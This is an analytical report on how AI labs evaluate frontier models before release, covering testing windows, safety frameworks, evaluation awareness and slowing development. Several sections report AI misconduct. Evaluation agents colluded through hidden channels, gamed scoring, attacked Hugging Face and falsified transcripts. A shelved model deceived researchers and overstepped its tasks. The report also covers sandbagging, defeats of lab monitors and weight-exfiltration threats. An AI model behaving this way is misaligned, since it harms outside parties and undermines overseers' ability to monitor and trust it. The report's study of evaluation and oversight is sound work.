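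OpenAI also uses outside testers. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by the UK institute and the evaluation company Apollo Research. These evaluations examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI published this card and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day each model was released, and Anthropic also publishes each card alongside the model. Same-day publication lets customers read about the risks from the start, but anyone outside the lab can point out weaknesses in the testing only after the model is in use.

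### Testing one version and releasing another

Labs save versions of a model, called snapshots, during training. Anthropic's evaluations of catastrophic risks from Mythos 5.1 relied partly on earlier snapshots, although Anthropic introduces the findings by stating that it ran all the evaluations on the final one. Participants in the red-teaming and the 16-hour exercise generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Several scores on the automated CB-1 tests also came from an earlier snapshot, because the final model refused too often.

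This claim relies on the two versions being similar, and it is fairly good, since they come from the same training run and Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in both. But Anthropic suspects that some of those weaknesses, such as poor scientific calibration, are worse in the helpful-only version. These weaknesses are among the company's main reasons for concluding that the model cannot replace rare specialists. If the final model has them to a lesser degree, the red-teamers tested a model slightly less dangerous than the one Anthropic released. Anthropic concedes that this modestly lowers its confidence and says it is working on the gap.

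OpenAI made a bolder claim of this kind in 2025, when it treated the safety results for GPT-5's thinking model as strong proxies for a "pro" setting that ran more computation in parallel, and did not repeat the tests in that setting. More computation usually makes a model more capable, so a clean result on the weaker setting is poor evidence about the stronger one, although a worrying result would carry over.

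METR's early testing of Mythos 5.2 gave Anthropic almost seven weeks to respond to any findings, but the model could change in that time. A short second test could largely address this problem. For example, if METR had run ten tasks on the early snapshot, it could repeat the three most informative ones on the release candidate and investigate further only if the scores had changed.

### What the safety frameworks require

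Since 2023, AI companies have published safety frameworks that state which dangers they will test for and how they will respond. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 that existed in December 2025. All but those of Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI included commitments on when or how often to evaluate models. Nine also set conditions for halting a deployment. These counts do not distinguish vague commitments from strict ones.

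Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had the strictest trigger for a new evaluation. It called for a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed that way. Anthropic defined "notably more capable" as a fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements in how people train and use the model. The last model assessed is a fixed reference, like the one that stops small changes to a medical device from adding up unnoticed.

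OpenAI's framework at the time covered every new frontier model the company planned to release, but incremental updates only if they brought an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. Like other systems of risk tiers, this approach depends on a quick test that can detect such an increase. Google DeepMind set alert thresholds below its critical capability levels, so that a model should be examined more closely before it becomes dangerous.

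Executives made the final decisions under both Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an officer designated for the policy made them. At OpenAI, senior leaders decided after hearing from an internal safety group, and the company reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. An executive who grants an exception is also responsible for the company's revenue, a conflict of interest that an FDA reviewer does not have.

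Anthropic's September 2026 card describes a process that leaves more to judgment. Anthropic tests each model, but says it may omit "high-effort" work such as uplift trials when a model does not push the frontier, because the result would probably not change the risk assessment. It may also spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards for that threshold are already in place. A full risk report covers all of Anthropic's models together and comes out on its own schedule. The August 2026 report covered the situation up to July 15, and later cards describe what each new model changes.

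OpenAI's framework does not allow it to deploy a model with "High" dangerous capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and at the "Critical" level it requires safeguards even during development. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in both biology and AI self-improvement. Critical is the top tier, so further evidence of cyber ability could not move the model into a stricter one. The remaining question is whether the safeguards hold, and testing that requires people to attack them.

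### Sorting the labs' shortcuts

Most of these practices have counterparts in medicine, finance or software:

| Practice | Type of response |
|---|---|
| Giving METR ten business days for three to five tasks | Compressed review |
| Skipping uplift trials for a model that does not push the frontier | Risk tier |
| Applying red-team results from an earlier snapshot to the final model | Similarity claim |
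| Treating a model as dangerous without settling the question, and adding safeguards | Provisional release |
| Adding results from updated tests after the release | Deferred review |

The last practice, updating evaluations after release, is the mildest documented here. On September 22, almost three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) added a note to the model's card saying that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and now included the model's results on the new versions. OpenAI had run the original tests before release, so the update improved existing evidence. Releasing a model before the first results were in would be much riskier.

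Provisional release works better for CB-1 than it usually does for drugs. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident that Mythos 5.1 can help someone make a known weapon, but treats the model as if it can. The compensating controls include software that screens requests as they arrive, rewards for people who report ways around it, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic has no deadline for settling the question. That would normally be a serious defect, but the company has already assumed the worse answer, so more evidence about the model's ability could show only that the controls were unnecessary.

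All of this depends on the controls. Anthropic had found no bypass that it rated critical in Fable 5.1's safeguards, but that finding covers only the attacks people had tried. On CB-2, Anthropic instead assumed the more favorable answer, judging with some uncertainty that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the threshold. It still restricted access to some biology research more tightly than it had for weaker models, which protects against part of the harm if that judgment is wrong.

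### When a model passes every test

A capability test can reassure a lab only if the model fails it despite a serious attempt to elicit the ability, because that failure is evidence of a limit. If the model succeeds, the tester learns that it can do at least that much, so the tester needs a harder task to find the limit.

METR (2026) could not establish an upper bound on Mythos 5's abilities with the minimal set of tasks it had chosen to get one quickly. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR tested had solved before. METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a bound by testing alone. A little extra information from Anthropic suggested that the model was roughly in line with earlier progress.

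An earlier estimate shows how imprecise results become near the top of a test. METR often measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, during a limited window in March 2026 and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The true figure could be anywhere from one long working day to well over a working week.

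Harder tasks are slow to build. Suppose METR wants 50 new tasks that each take an expert 40 hours, and has two experts complete each one to measure how long people need. That is 4,000 hours, or about two years of work for one person, before any model has attempted a task. Twenty people could do it in five weeks, but they would have to be the kind of experts the labs are also trying to hire.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic stopped running its older automated tests of AI research because recent models had beaten the best human scores. It has built a replacement called CoBench, which gives a model Anthropic's code and records as they stood at a past moment and asks it to find the cause of a real problem that engineers solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and takes Mythos 5.1's result as evidence that the model cannot do so. A test made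 from past work should be harder to exhaust than a public benchmark, but outsiders cannot run it.

Anthropic also combines many benchmarks into one index. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, with a 95% interval of about 158 to 169. The previous high score was Opus 5's 160.73, with an interval of 157 to 167. The index can show a large gain, but it cannot reliably rank two models this close together.

Sometimes a test is inconclusive. When Anthropic tested whether a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign, the score fell within the range for its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets, and it released the model. Those reasons are sensible, but they also mean that no score on this test could have cleared the model.

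### How results become judgments

As tests become less conclusive, labs rely more on opinion. In the card for Fable 5, Anthropic called its decision that the model fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The most important evidence about the risk of Mythos 5.1 taking over AI research was that Anthropic's staff had used it in their daily work and did not think it was close to replacing them. This evidence is useful and was gathered over a longer period than most tests allow, but it is the opinion of employees whose own jobs are the standard of comparison.

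Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes such decisions as "ultimately a function of vibes", while granting that most of them turn out well. In the new model's biology tests, graders estimated that the reports teams produced with it would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but asks what higher number would have changed the decision. A lab could answer by setting a pass mark before the test, much as manufacturers of AI medical software agree on later changes in advance.

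Applying a numerical safety threshold still requires judgment. Anthropic said it cleared Mythos 5.1 partly because it saw no sustained doubling of its research pace that it could attribute to AI. METR then made a separate, fuller assessment of research at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz reports that it estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3. Four days after that assessment appeared, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and still classified it as below the threshold, which Mowshowitz thinks was wrong. If the standard was still a doubling, METR's best estimate was just below it and its upper estimate was well above. Someone still has to decide whether a model passes when the best estimate is below the limit or only when the evidence rules out a higher value, which is the safer rule for a catastrophic risk.

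### Models that recognize a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better than it would in actual use. Anthropic looks for this in its automated audits, which put a model in many situations and check for bad behavior. Investigators use tools that read the model's internal state, and a second model scores from 1 to 10 how much the tested model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

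cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this recognition changes the model's behavior. The effect could be large enough to mislead. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of situations that it takes to be real and never in those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 32% of tests, the audit finds misbehavior in 1.36% of them. If a later model recognizes 43%, the figure falls to 1.14%. The newer model looks about 16% better behaved, although people who use it will see no improvement.

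These audits measure how a model behaves, while dangerous-capability evaluations measure what it can do. A model that recognized a dangerous-capability evaluation could deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring found no instances of sandbagging in Mythos 5.1. It did find that the model was among Anthropic's most capable at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

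Evaluators have more work at every stage when a model can recognize that it is being tested. They have to make their scenarios more realistic, look inside the model for signs of recognition, and ideally run the same scenario with and without clues that it is a test. Outside groups that can only send prompts and read answers cannot look inside the model, and if they have ten days, they will probably have to take much of its good behavior at face value.

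### The case for a short final window

The labs can reasonably answer complaints about short testing windows by saying that most of the testing happens earlier. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots of a model during training and bases its decision on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Its staff also use the model before release. OpenAI automates tests and also monitors training for dangerous actions. In August 2026, while preparing to release Astra, OpenAI reported that it monitored all the model's work as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and would interrupt high-risk activity.

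If a lab tests snapshots for eight weeks and then spends one week repeating the main tests on the final version, the relevant period is nine weeks. Mozilla's overlapping Firefox versions worked similarly. A long final window would also make users wait for better safeguards as well as new abilities.

The argument is strongest for automated tests, which a lab can run on every snapshot. But models are saturating these tests, and Anthropic calls its automated biology tests "necessary but not sufficient". Red-teaming and uplift studies take people's time, so a lab may run them only once, on an early snapshot. It must then argue that the final model is similar enough for the results to apply. Predictions from past trends can also be wrong. Anthropic's index jumped with Mythos Preview, a jump the company regards as a one-time event. Anyone relying on the earlier trend would have underestimated that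 model, and only tests of the model itself could have corrected the mistake.

The larger weakness is that early testing is mostly internal. A lab may have studied a model for months before an outside group gets two weeks to test it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued in remarks quoted by Axios that outsiders should also test during training, because a dangerous model could do harm before release. METR came closer to this in its recent work with Anthropic. It saw an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2, and its separate assessment drew on much more internal information than an ordinary pre-release test. If outsiders regularly had that kind of access, a short final testing window would be much easier to defend.

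### Whether outside findings change anything

More access would accomplish little if labs ignored the results. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, gives the best available figures. It covers 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings. Of these, 211 identified a possible safety hazard in a particular model or developer, judged by the companies' own frameworks, and 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.

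Companies made no specific and proportionate public response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). To count, a response had to be a step such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or limiting access, and the company had to link it explicitly to the finding. The researchers found that governments took up 40 of the 211 findings in policy to some extent, and took binding action in only one case.

The 86% may include findings that companies acted on, since a lab might fix a problem without announcing it, or credit its own staff. It may also have good reason to keep quiet about security flaws. The figure doesn't measure the effect on release decisions either. Some outside evaluators test models that are already public, so their findings come too late to delay a release. Anthropic says that its outside testers' input contributes to its launch decisions, which may well be true, but the public has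 almost no way to check.

Outside evaluators also have little power to make demands, because one who delays a release may not get to test the next. METR worked on the three most recent models in the table without pay, which removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic could review and edit its summaries before METR approved the final text. METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side", and he blamed voluntary access for the short windows and limited connections.

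The Belfer researchers compared these arrangements with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and recommended formal rules for access, responses and follow-up checks. A rule on responses would be the easiest to start with, because it would not have to delay a release. The lab would answer each serious outside finding in its system card, stating what it had changed or why it had changed nothing. Readers could then tell a finding the lab had considered and rejected from one it never addressed.

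## Whether these methods suit dangerous AI capabilities

Dangerous-capability evaluations test for two kinds of danger. In misuse, a person gets a model to help with something harmful, such as a cyberattack. In misalignment, the model itself pursues something its developer and users did not intend. A lab can limit misuse by controlling who has access to a model, but access controls do much less to prevent harm from misalignment, because a misaligned model can cause harm while only the lab's own staff are using it.

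Staged rollout works if harm appears soon, can be traced to the release, stays small when few people are exposed, and can be reversed. The table applies these conditions to two kinds of misuse, misaligned agents inside a lab, and a model with freely downloadable weights (the numbers that training produces, which let anyone run the model). The ratings are rough judgments.

| | Harm appears soon | Someone can trace it | Number exposed limits it | Someone can reverse it |
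|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological attack | Fails | Partly holds | Fails | Fails |
| Help with cyberattacks | Partly holds | Partly holds | Partly holds | Partly holds |
| Misaligned agents inside a lab | Partly holds | Partly holds | Fails | Partly holds |
| Published weights | Partly holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |

### Attacks that people carry out

Someone planning a biological attack could get help from a model and then work for months before causing any visible harm. If the police had a suspect after the attack, the AI lab could search its records of that person's requests. But investigators could not tell from the outbreak alone which model had helped, or whether any had.

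A small first group is almost useless as a test for this danger. Suppose one user in 10 million would attempt such an attack. A first stage of 10,000 users has a 0.1% chance of including that person, so a month without an attack is almost no evidence that a wider release would be safe. A release to 100 million users would include about ten such people, and a single success could kill many people who had never used the model. A small group can still test the safeguards, because many users try to get around a filter out of curiosity, and the lab can see their attempts the same day.

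These methods suit cyberattacks better. Some attacks do visible damage within hours, although others stay hidden for months. Victims can restore their systems and software makers can fix the flaw, but nobody can make stolen data secret again, and one attacker can hit thousands of computers.

Staging also helps in cybersecurity because, if the first users are defenders, they can find and repair flaws before attackers get the same help. Constantin (2026), in *"I take responsibility"*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had held Mythos back for four months. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix, 2026), Anthropic had trained a model of that class by February, gave it to a few partners for cyber defense, and opened it to the public in June once safeguards were ready. Amodei said the wait gave many companies a head start. That is plausible, but he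 was answering critics of the company, and no one can observe what would have happened without the wait.

Once a lab publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, so the lab can no longer limit the model to a first group of users or withdraw it. It also cannot see what people do with the model or block their requests. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out a less obvious problem in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Evaluators can rule out misuse only if they are better than attackers at finding a model's dangerous abilities. They may have that advantage while only they can use a version without safety training, or retrain the model to bring out a particular skill. They lose it once attackers can download the weights and do the same. A lab that intends to publish a model's weights can still offer the model through its own service for several months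 first, which gives it at least one stage it can reverse.

### Agents that broke out of an evaluation

The best evidence on misaligned agents inside a lab comes from a July 2026 incident at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

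OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Some had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about ways to cheat. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

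The harm appeared quickly but was harder to trace. The agents began communicating on July 8, and the attack started on July 11. The investigators had over a thousand transcripts, but these were so long that AI agents had to do much of the reading, and the investigators describe those agents as often unreliable. A small part of the activity was missing from the data, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined.

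Limiting the number of customers would have made no difference, because no customers were involved. The number of agents mattered a great deal. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. A pilot with a dozen agents might have looked safe. OpenAI could stop the agents but could not undo the break-in. If a model ever copied its weights to an outside computer, OpenAI could not shut that copy down.

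Redwood Research adds two details that bear on when a lab should test. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI was preparing for the public, accounted for only about 5% of the activity, and most of the rest apparently came from a model OpenAI was using internally. OpenAI has also said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, about two months before the attack.

### Looking for a cheap sign of danger

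Risk tiers and similarity claims need a quick way to tell when a new model may have crossed a danger threshold. The easiest candidate is the amount of computation used in training, since a lab knows it before the model is finished. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, notes that the European Union's AI Act by default treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk, and that California's SB 53 sets its limit at 10²⁶. These limits are useful for excluding small models, but a lab cannot use them to determine which of its largest models needs the most testing. Better training methods can also make a model more capable without extra computation.

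Even an unchanged model can turn out to be more dangerous than it looked. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the instances of a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. The old result would have been badly misleading even about the same model, let alone a similar one.

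Many safety frameworks rely on precursors, milder abilities that are supposed to appear before the dangerous ones. For example, a model that can repair a simple laboratory plan might be a sign that a later model will be able to write a difficult one. This approach can fail if the gap between the two abilities is small and a model crosses it between evaluations. Frequent releases reduce that risk if every version is tested, because each version changes less from the last. They do not help if one improvement produces both abilities at once, which Barnett and Thiergart also consider possible.

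Labs also survey their own staff to judge risk. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic had done this for the risk from automated research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also found that people's estimates on such questions are poorly calibrated.

Trends are probably the best of these signs, and METR drew on trends from earlier models when it assessed Mythos 5.1. But trends would not have predicted the jump with Mythos Preview, and a lab most needs a warning when there is a sudden jump.

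None of these signs is reliable enough to justify skipping tests on a model, but they can still show when more testing is needed. If a model's score on a quick benchmark jumps, the lab should run the slower tests. The lab learns fairly little from a flat score, and could find out how much by occasionally picking a minor version at random and evaluating it fully, as a bank can do with its low-tier models.

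### How testing effort affects the delay

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, present a mathematical model of how late evaluators may be in noticing that AI has crossed a threshold. It assumes that:

- evaluators can rank dangers on a single scale, with each test aimed at some level
- an AI system always fails tests above its true level, so there are no false alarms
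- evaluators take the highest level that any test detects as their estimate
- results persist, so an old test that missed a danger will keep missing it

The estimate is therefore never too high, and it is usually too low. How far it falls short depends on the sensitivity of the tests, k, which is roughly how many successful detections to expect per unit of the scale. If k is constant and the AI system is d units past the threshold, the chance that nobody has noticed is

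e^(−kd).

In the paper's example, danger is scored from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and each step of AI progress adds one point. One testing program is four times as sensitive as the other, and the paper's results fit sensitivities of k = 2 and k = 0.5. One step after danger crosses the threshold, the chance that nobody has noticed is 14% with the more sensitive program and 61% with the less sensitive one.

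The example then cuts both programs' sensitivity above level 6 to 0.1, as might happen if evaluators ran out of money to build harder tests. A crossing is "missed" if nobody notices it before danger reaches the top of the scale.

| | Stronger program | Weaker program |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay, full range tested | 0.5 steps | 1.5 steps |
| Chance missed, full range tested | under 0.01% | 8% |
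| Average delay, few tests above level 6 | just under 0.5 steps | 1.27 steps |
| Chance missed, few tests above level 6 | 9% | 41% |

If the stronger program's tests run out just past the threshold, it misses the crossing about as often as a program that is a quarter as sensitive but covers the whole range. Extra effort on familiar tests cannot make up for a lack of harder ones. If the threshold is well above the level where testing drops off, both programs miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

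The weaker program's average delay also falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 when its testing gets worse, because the average covers only crossings that someone noticed, and many late detections have become complete misses. A lab that tracked only its delays would think it had improved.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured k for a real set of tests. The example also leaves out the weeks needed to run an evaluation, and a model that deliberately does badly would break its assumptions. Still, it gives a good reason to build tests well beyond the current threshold, along with some near the current level of ability, though this is difficult at present. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

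A recent case shows how long the delay can be. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published that judgment 16 weeks later, on November 5. By then, Anthropic had released two newer models.

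Detecting a danger early also helps little if nobody believes the result. Bova and colleagues warn that staff close to a deadline may dismiss a first warning as a false alarm and spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal.

### Restrictions in place of evidence

A provisional release is safest when its restrictions would limit the harm even if the missing evidence later showed that the model was dangerous. The essay on public deployment suggests that biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks but easier to handle by refusing requests, because few defenders need that kind of help. In cybersecurity, the person repairing a flaw often asks the same questions as the person exploiting it. A lab therefore has to check who its users are, which takes longer and keeps out many honest people.

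A lab can switch off a model that runs on its own computers within minutes, whereas the FDA has taken years to remove some drugs. But the lab first has to notice a problem, and it cannot take back instructions that a user has already saved. Withdrawing access could still stop an attacker partway through a cyberattack, but the first clear sign of a biological attack might be people falling ill, so restrictions against that use have to work from the day the model is released.

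The protection is also temporary. Since January 2026, the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed models by an average of about four months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. If that continues, by about the spring of 2027 people will be able to download models with the abilities that labs restrict today. The average is for general ability, and the delay could be longer for a particular skill in biology. A lab or government that relies on restricted access should still decide in advance how to use that time, for example to repair software or improve the screening of DNA orders.

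For misaligned agents, the restrictions consist of limited access and monitoring. The July incident is a reason for caution about both, since OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents. METR staff also spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems that monitor agents inside Anthropic in March 2026, and another three weeks doing the same at OpenAI in October, where a Redwood employee took part. They found new vulnerabilities at both labs. The labs can now try to repair these weaknesses, but the findings suggest that a lab can't yet treat monitoring as a full substitute for knowing how its model behaves.

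### Harm before the public gate

Relying on a release gate at public launch means assuming that little can go wrong during training or internal testing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research disputes that assumption. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo, Hobbhahn and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that develop them, and call this internal use a key source of both benefits and risks.

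A lab's own agents write code, run experiments and may have access to the systems that train the next model. If one of them is misaligned and capable enough, it could get past internal security and copy its weights elsewhere, or influence how its successor is trained. An evaluation just before public release would come too late to prevent either. The Hugging Face attack shows that agents can cause real harm outside a lab during a test, without any public release, though it does not show that current models can copy their weights out of a lab or influence their successors' training.

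Models can also spend a long time inside a lab before that gate. According to the essay, Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on February 24, 2026, so staff had it for months while the public did not. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report, which covered the period up to July 15, disclosed another internal model that was better than anything the company had released. If Anthropic released that model on September 1, the company had it for at least 48 days beforehand. These two cases do not establish a typical gap, and the first was unusually long because Anthropic chose to wait.

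A gap of the same length also covers more progress than it used to. The 1.9-fold speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic is based on benchmark scores and has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that rate, four months brings as much progress as about 7.6 months did before October 2025, or 6 to 11 months across the interval. When METR included models from all developers, it found a speed-up of only 1.4 times.

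The essay also argues that delaying public release can do harm. A longer delay leaves outsiders knowing less about what AI can do, gives independent safety researchers weaker models to study, and limits access to the best models to a few people. Meanwhile, the lab keeps using the internal model to help build its successor. The essay tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless the lab also slows development and internal use. For models close to automating AI research, it even suggests that companies should release them publicly before using them for their own research.

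### Why public release still matters for misuse

Public release multiplies the number of people who might misuse a model. If one person in 10 million would attempt a biological attack, a lab with 5,000 employees has a 0.05% chance of employing one, while 100 million users would include about ten. Employees have also been through a hiring process, and the lab can monitor what they do. The protection from limiting access to employees depends on good security, because a thief who stole the weights would get around it.

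The essay accepts part of this. It considers delay good for reducing misuse in the short term, of unclear value over one to five years, and probably bad after that, because society would be less prepared for a sudden jump in the capabilities available to everyone. It also judges the catastrophic risk from models at the level of Mythos to be quite low. This is a reasonable case against long delays for such models, but it is much weaker for a model that could really help someone make a biological weapon, since a few months of early misuse could cause a catastrophe. Releasing such a model to the public first, so that staff do not use it untested for research, would reduce the danger from internal use but greatly increase the danger of public misuse.

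Misuse and misaligned behavior call for checks at different points. To prevent misuse, a lab needs to check its safeguards each time it widens access, from a few partners to all customers, and most carefully before it publishes the weights. To prevent misaligned behavior, it needs evidence that its own agents will behave safely before it gives them long unsupervised tasks, contact with many other agents, or access to important systems. A customer launch adds little to the risk of misaligned behavior if agents with wider permissions have already been working inside the lab for months.

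Internal use changes constantly, so a single test at the start is not enough. In a June progress report, METR (2026) calls periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than assessments of one model at its public release. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR's proposal for such assessments, covers three questions: what a developer's internal incidents show and whether training may be hiding worse misalignment, whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's progress.

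Laws have so far focused on public release. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks before releasing a frontier model to the public. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would include reporting on the risks of internal use.

Assessments inside a company take a lot of work, and the public may see only part of the result. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean readers have to take much of METR's reasoning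 on trust.

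## Slowing development to match evaluation

METR took eleven weeks to assess Anthropic, slightly longer than Anthropic or OpenAI recently took to replace its best public model. A lab that wants evaluations of that depth for every model has to slow down, either by holding back a finished model or by starting the next one later. It can do this alone or under a rule that also binds its rivals.

### Four brakes

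A lab or a government can slow things down at four points:

- Holding a release keeps a finished model from customers until the evidence is in.
- Waiting before internal use keeps a new model from the lab's own staff and agents, except for testing.
- Delaying training postpones the next model.
- Capping the industry's pace sets a common limit on how fast every lab may advance.

If a lab delays a model's release, it can get the evaluation results before customers use the model. But the lab may already be using the model in its own agents, and the evaluators still have as many models to test. Delaying internal use too reduces the danger inside the lab, provided the evaluators finish before the delay ends. Delaying training slows the arrival of new models, so the evaluation backlog grows more slowly. An industry-wide cap has the same effect at every lab and makes each lab less afraid that a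 rival will overtake it.

A single delay gives only temporary relief. Suppose again that a company ships a version every 5 weeks and its one team needs 8 weeks to evaluate each. The team finishes evaluating the fifth version 20 weeks after it ships. If the company delays that version by 6 weeks, the wait falls to 14 weeks, but it climbs back to 17 for the sixth version and 20 for the seventh. To stop the queue from growing, the company has to leave at least 8 weeks between versions from then on or hire a second team.

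### A shelved model and a late start

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, soon after GPT-6 Astra. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report on the internal tests, in which the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Such faults matter most when a model works without human help, and people had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at that than its predecessor.

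A release gate worked in this case. OpenAI got the results in time and acted on them, although it presumably wanted to sell the model. The commercial cost may have been modest, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, about two to seven weeks after customers would have received the shelved model. But OpenAI chose the standard and judged the result, so outsiders can't tell how bad a model has to be to fail. Canceling a release also doesn't by itself stop a lab from using the model internally.

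Anthropic has applied three of the four brakes. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and limited internal use of one model until it had done more testing.

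The company will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable. The wording quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) does not rule out other internal uses during the wait or make its end depend on a test result. Häggström, who wants the labs to stop, compares the offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

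annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, had proposed a stricter version three weeks earlier. A lab would file a hash (a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights) with an auditor. It could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The hash addresses a problem that outside testers have now, because the lab could not test one version and use another. The rule would cover any model substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, which is a fixed reference. Training could continue in the meantime. Staff would always work with a version a few weeks old while newer ones went through testing, much as Mozilla kept several versions of Firefox in its test channels at once.

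### How six weeks could become three days

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, has estimated how much Anthropic's steps would delay dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a median training delay of only 2 to 3 days but notes that the true figure is probably slightly higher.

The figure comes from a mathematical model of AI progress described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The model is based on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better methods, and each milestone requires a certain amount of it. One milestone is an AI so useful that a lab would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. To estimate how much effective compute that takes, the forecasters extend the trend in how much AI already speeds up programmers. They can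 then compare the dates of later milestones with and without a delay.

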